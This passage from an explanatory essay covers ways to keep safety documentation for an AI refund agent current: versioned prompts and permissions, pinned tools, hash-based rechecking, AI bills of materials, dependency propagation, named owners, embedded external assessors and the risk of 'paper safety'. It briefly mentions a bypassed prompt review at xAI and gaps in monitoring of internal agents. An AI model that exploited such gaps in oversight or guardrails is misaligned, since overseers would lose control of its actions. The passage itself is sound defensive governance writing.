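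Change control alone would not have corrected the Nimrod's safety case, because an organisation that starts from a false description can record every later change perfectly and still have a false description. Suppose the shop's engineers added `resend_refund`, which pays customers without a policy check, before they wrote the baseline. A baseline copied from an old diagram would omit the tool, while one copied from the running system would include it as though someone had approved it. Before the shop adopts a baseline, someone has to compare it with both the running system and the intended safeguards.

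### Versioned prompts and permissions

*AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, an undated guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies to keep agents' system prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions in a versioned store with restricted access. It also advises them to require a documented reason and sign-off for each change to the live system. Finally, it recommends a program that regularly compares the development, test and live versions and raises an alert about any difference that no approved change explains. This would catch, for instance, a guardrail that someone switched off during an incident and forgot to restore.

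The main drawback is delay, because even a small change in wording has to wait for a reviewer. AWS gives no evidence that the practice reduces failures, and it sells several of the tools it recommends. The reasoning is sound, but the two Grok incidents of 2025 suggest that a versioned store protects the shop only if nobody can deploy a prompt by another route and every instruction to the model comes from the store. In May someone bypassed xAI's existing review process, and in July unwanted instructions came from code outside the main prompt.

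A documented reason for a change may be as useful as the sign-off. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that only about 7% of commit messages explained a prompt change in any detail. If the shop's engineers had to write one sentence explaining why they added a refund rule, the next person to shorten the prompt would be more likely to know whether the rule matters.

Permissions need the same treatment, including those users create while they work. When an employee clicks "always allow", the harness could save the new rule as a proposed change and apply it only after the risk manager agrees. This would be slower than the way most harnesses work now, but a rule that lets later refunds go through without a person's approval changes the design.

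### Pinned tools

Pinning a tool means accepting only a specified version of it. An engineer can usually pin a package that the shop installs by adding a line to a settings file. The shop can't pin the code on the warehouse company's server, but it can save the approved tool definition and have the harness reject any other.

This protects claim 5 of the shop's design, which requires the tool definitions recorded at approval. It may also help the agent work well, since experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that agents do best with the versions their testers used. But a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone approves a newer version. A rejected definition also leaves the agent without an order lookup until staff review the change, which could take a long time on a Saturday night.

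The test by Chen and colleagues showed that pinning a tool's definition doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep behaving the same way. The shop can therefore state in its safety document that it uses the approved definition, but it needs regular tests to support a claim about what the tool does.

### Rechecking a document when its subject changes

The shop can also link a document to the exact text it describes. When staff assess the order lookup, they save a hash of its definition with their assessment. A program later fetches the current definition and computes its hash. If the hashes differ, the program marks the assessment as out of date and sends a request to repeat it.

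Bharti estimated the cost of this method for the public registry of Model Context Protocol servers, which had 18,966 entries at the end of the study. The alternative is to judge every description again on a fixed schedule.

| Method | Descriptions to judge again per day | Longest time a judgement stays out of date |
|---|---|---|
| When the hash changes | About 39 | Until the next comparison of hashes |
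| Full sweep every week | About 2,700 | A week |
| Full sweep every month | About 630 | A month |

Comparing hashes costs very little, so this method saves a great deal of work wherever a person or an expensive model makes the judgement.

Watching only the suppliers that change most often can miss most later changes. In Bharti's test, rechecking the 5% of servers whose descriptions had changed most caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. That share falls to about 10% if servers that joined the registry later are included.

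Past changes helped predict future ones. A server whose description had changed in the first half of the study was 4.8 times as likely as others to change it again in the second half. But few servers had such a history. In one version of the test, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description during the training period, and a 5% budget was enough to recheck 609 servers. Beyond that, the ranking had almost no change history to use, so a bigger budget would have added servers more or less arbitrarily.

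Expiry dates caught little outdated text. In Bharti's scanner, 747 judgements referred to text no longer in the registry, but only 13 of them had passed their expiry date. The other 734 would have stayed in use if the scanner had relied on dates alone. Expiry dates are more useful for things that can't be hashed, such as how carefully staff read refund requests or whether customers have learned to split their claims.

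The comparison has to process both texts the same way. Bharti's first attempt flagged 781 judgements as outdated, but 34 were false alarms because one program removed spaces at the ends of the text before computing the hash and the other didn't. The scanner had also been reading old copies of the registry, so Bharti made it reject any copy more than 24 hours old.

All these figures are for the registry's short descriptions. The shop should compute the hash from the full definition that its harness receives, but the code behind the tool may have changed even if the hash matches.

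### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, with their versions and origins. If researchers discover a security hole in a package, a company can search its lists to see which products are affected. For the shop, the list would record the version of the harness, so an upgrade that changed the default instructions would at least appear as a new version number.

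Quessadda-Vial argues that these lists leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour, since they were designed mainly for packages, datasets and build processes. An AI bill of materials would need to include the prompts, models, tools, permissions and policies, and how they depend on each other. It would have the same weakness as any list of a supplier's products, because the shop can record its model's name but can't list what the supplier runs under that name.

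Quessadda-Vial compared five current products for managing agents, including LangSmith and Langfuse, and found that all of them keep prompt versions but none provides a fixed baseline of the whole configuration. Quessadda-Vial proposes an alternative in the same paper, so the products' makers might rate them more favorably.

A complete list would show, for example, that the shop's agent has a web search tool, but not whether anyone assessed the risk of sending customers' names to a search company.

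### Documents generated from the live configuration

Much of a safety document is facts that a program can look up. Each night, the shop could use the deployed configuration to generate a page listing the live tools, the model's name, the approval limit and the hash of the prompt. Nobody would have to remember to update it. Generated documents could prevent many errors like those at Munich Re, where developers had made legitimate changes without recording them.

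Automatically updated pages could also hide a missing safeguard. If an engineer raised the approval limit from $200 to $500 without permission, the page would accurately show $500 the next morning. The shop needs to keep the approved value in a separate file that the program can read but not edit, and print the approved and current values side by side.

A program also can't supply the reasons. It can report that the limit is $200, but someone has to write down that the shop chose $200 because it could tolerate losses of that size. The shop would probably do best to generate the facts automatically and write the argument by hand. The written part would then be short enough to read and would change only when the reasoning did.

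The effort is mostly in building the generator, which also needs testing. If it reads the configuration file but the harness loads its settings from somewhere else, it will produce a false page every night, and people may trust that page more because a program wrote it.

### Following a change through its dependencies

A change to one part can make documents about other parts out of date. Suppose the policy check uses the order lookup to find what a customer paid. If the warehouse company changes the lookup, the shop has to reconsider the lookup, the policy check, and the refund process that relies on the check.

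Agentic Configuration Management, Quessadda-Vial's proposed system, automatically works out how a change to one part affects the parts that depend on it. It saves every version of each part permanently and treats a baseline as a set of exact versions. Engineers record which parts depend on which, and each type of dependency has a rule for passing on effects. A "blocking" dependency can stop the dependent part from being used until someone reassesses it, a "warning" dependency only flags it for attention, and other types pass nothing on.

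When someone changes a part, the software marks it "local". It then marks the parts that depend on it "propagated", then the parts that depend on those, and so on. If $\iota^{(k)}$ stands for all the marks after $k$ rounds, each round computes

$$\iota^{(k+1)} = \text{Prop}\left(\iota^{(k)}\right)$$

and the process ends when a round changes nothing. It always ends, because there are finitely many parts and a mark can only become more serious. The final marks don't mean that anything has failed, only that someone should reassess those parts before relying on them.

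Quessadda-Vial tested the software on configurations from three agent frameworks. It gave the expected result in all 27 scenarios, but the expected results came from the model's own definitions, so this mainly shows that the program follows its design. Quessadda-Vial also measured how far changes spread in nine further cases. In a configuration of 11 parts, a small change affected two parts and a new model affected five. The software reduced the number of items left to inspect by 62% to 85%, though the study did not measure whether this saved time.

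Another test compared the method with a simpler check that covers only direct dependencies. In a configuration of 13 parts, the simpler check found six of the nine affected parts and the full method found all nine. Quessadda-Vial built this configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so the result shows that the simpler check can miss affected parts but doesn't show how often that happens.

These results show that the approach is feasible, but not that companies using it have fewer failures or more accurate safety documents. The method also depends on a complete record of dependencies. For one framework, CrewAI, engineers had to supply part of the structure by hand because the system determines it only while running. If nobody at the shop had recorded that the policy check uses the order lookup, the software would report that changing the lookup has no effect on refunds.

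### Named owners

Someone has to act when a program marks a document as out of date. The simplest arrangement is to give each safety claim a named owner, with a deputy for holidays. At the shop, the risk manager might own the claim that a person approves every large refund. The owner would receive the alerts, decide whether the evidence still supports the claim, and have the authority to switch off refunds in the meantime.

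Naming the people responsible for a safety document takes little effort, but the Nimrod case shows that it is not enough. BAE Systems, the ministry's project team and the independent adviser QinetiQ all had people responsible for the safety case, and each organisation could assume that another had checked it. BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had finished the work. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

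An owner therefore needs enough time and knowledge to check the claim, and should have to look at the system itself. For example, before renewing the claim about large refunds, the shop's risk manager could pick ten recent payments and find the person who approved each one.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor can check claims that a company would like to believe, provided the assessor has better access than QinetiQ used. Two leading AI companies have begun to offer such access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November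 2026). Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

It is too early to tell whether these arrangements keep safety documents accurate, but there is some evidence that close access reveals problems. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An outsider with only OpenAI's published documents would have had little chance of finding such gaps.

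Few companies could attract or afford resident assessors. The shop could instead ask its accountants, or a colleague from another department, to choose some refunds and trace them from the customer's message to the payment. Whoever does this would need access to the payment company's records, because examples selected by the agent's engineers would show only what the engineers already knew.

### When paperwork replaces attention

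All these practices produce records, and people may start to look after the records instead of the system. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". He argues that military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. They were long and hard to read, treated trivial hazards like catastrophic ones, and were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find ways it might not be. Outside consultants wrote many of them, and auditors checked the process more than the content.

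The problem also occurs outside the armed forces. Haddon-Cave cites evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Automated checks could make this worse for AI agents, because staff who see a report every morning that all the hashes match may stop asking whether the approved design was any good.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. The review recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. They should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. The organisation that operates the equipment should write them itself, with a major role for the people who use and maintain it.

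These recommendations come from an investigation of one accident and from expert testimony, not from a comparison of organisations that did and didn't follow them. But they directly address the failures in the Nimrod case. The safety case was written without involving the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, who knew most about its condition.

For the shop, this means having the staff who approve refunds help write the document. They may know that most large requests arrive on Monday morning, when nobody has time to open each order, or that the approval screen doesn't show whether the policy check has run. An engineer comparing configuration files would find neither problem. The shop can also use Dykstra's timing test to check whether anyone uses the document. If nobody notices a changed safeguard for a month, a longer document is unlikely to help.
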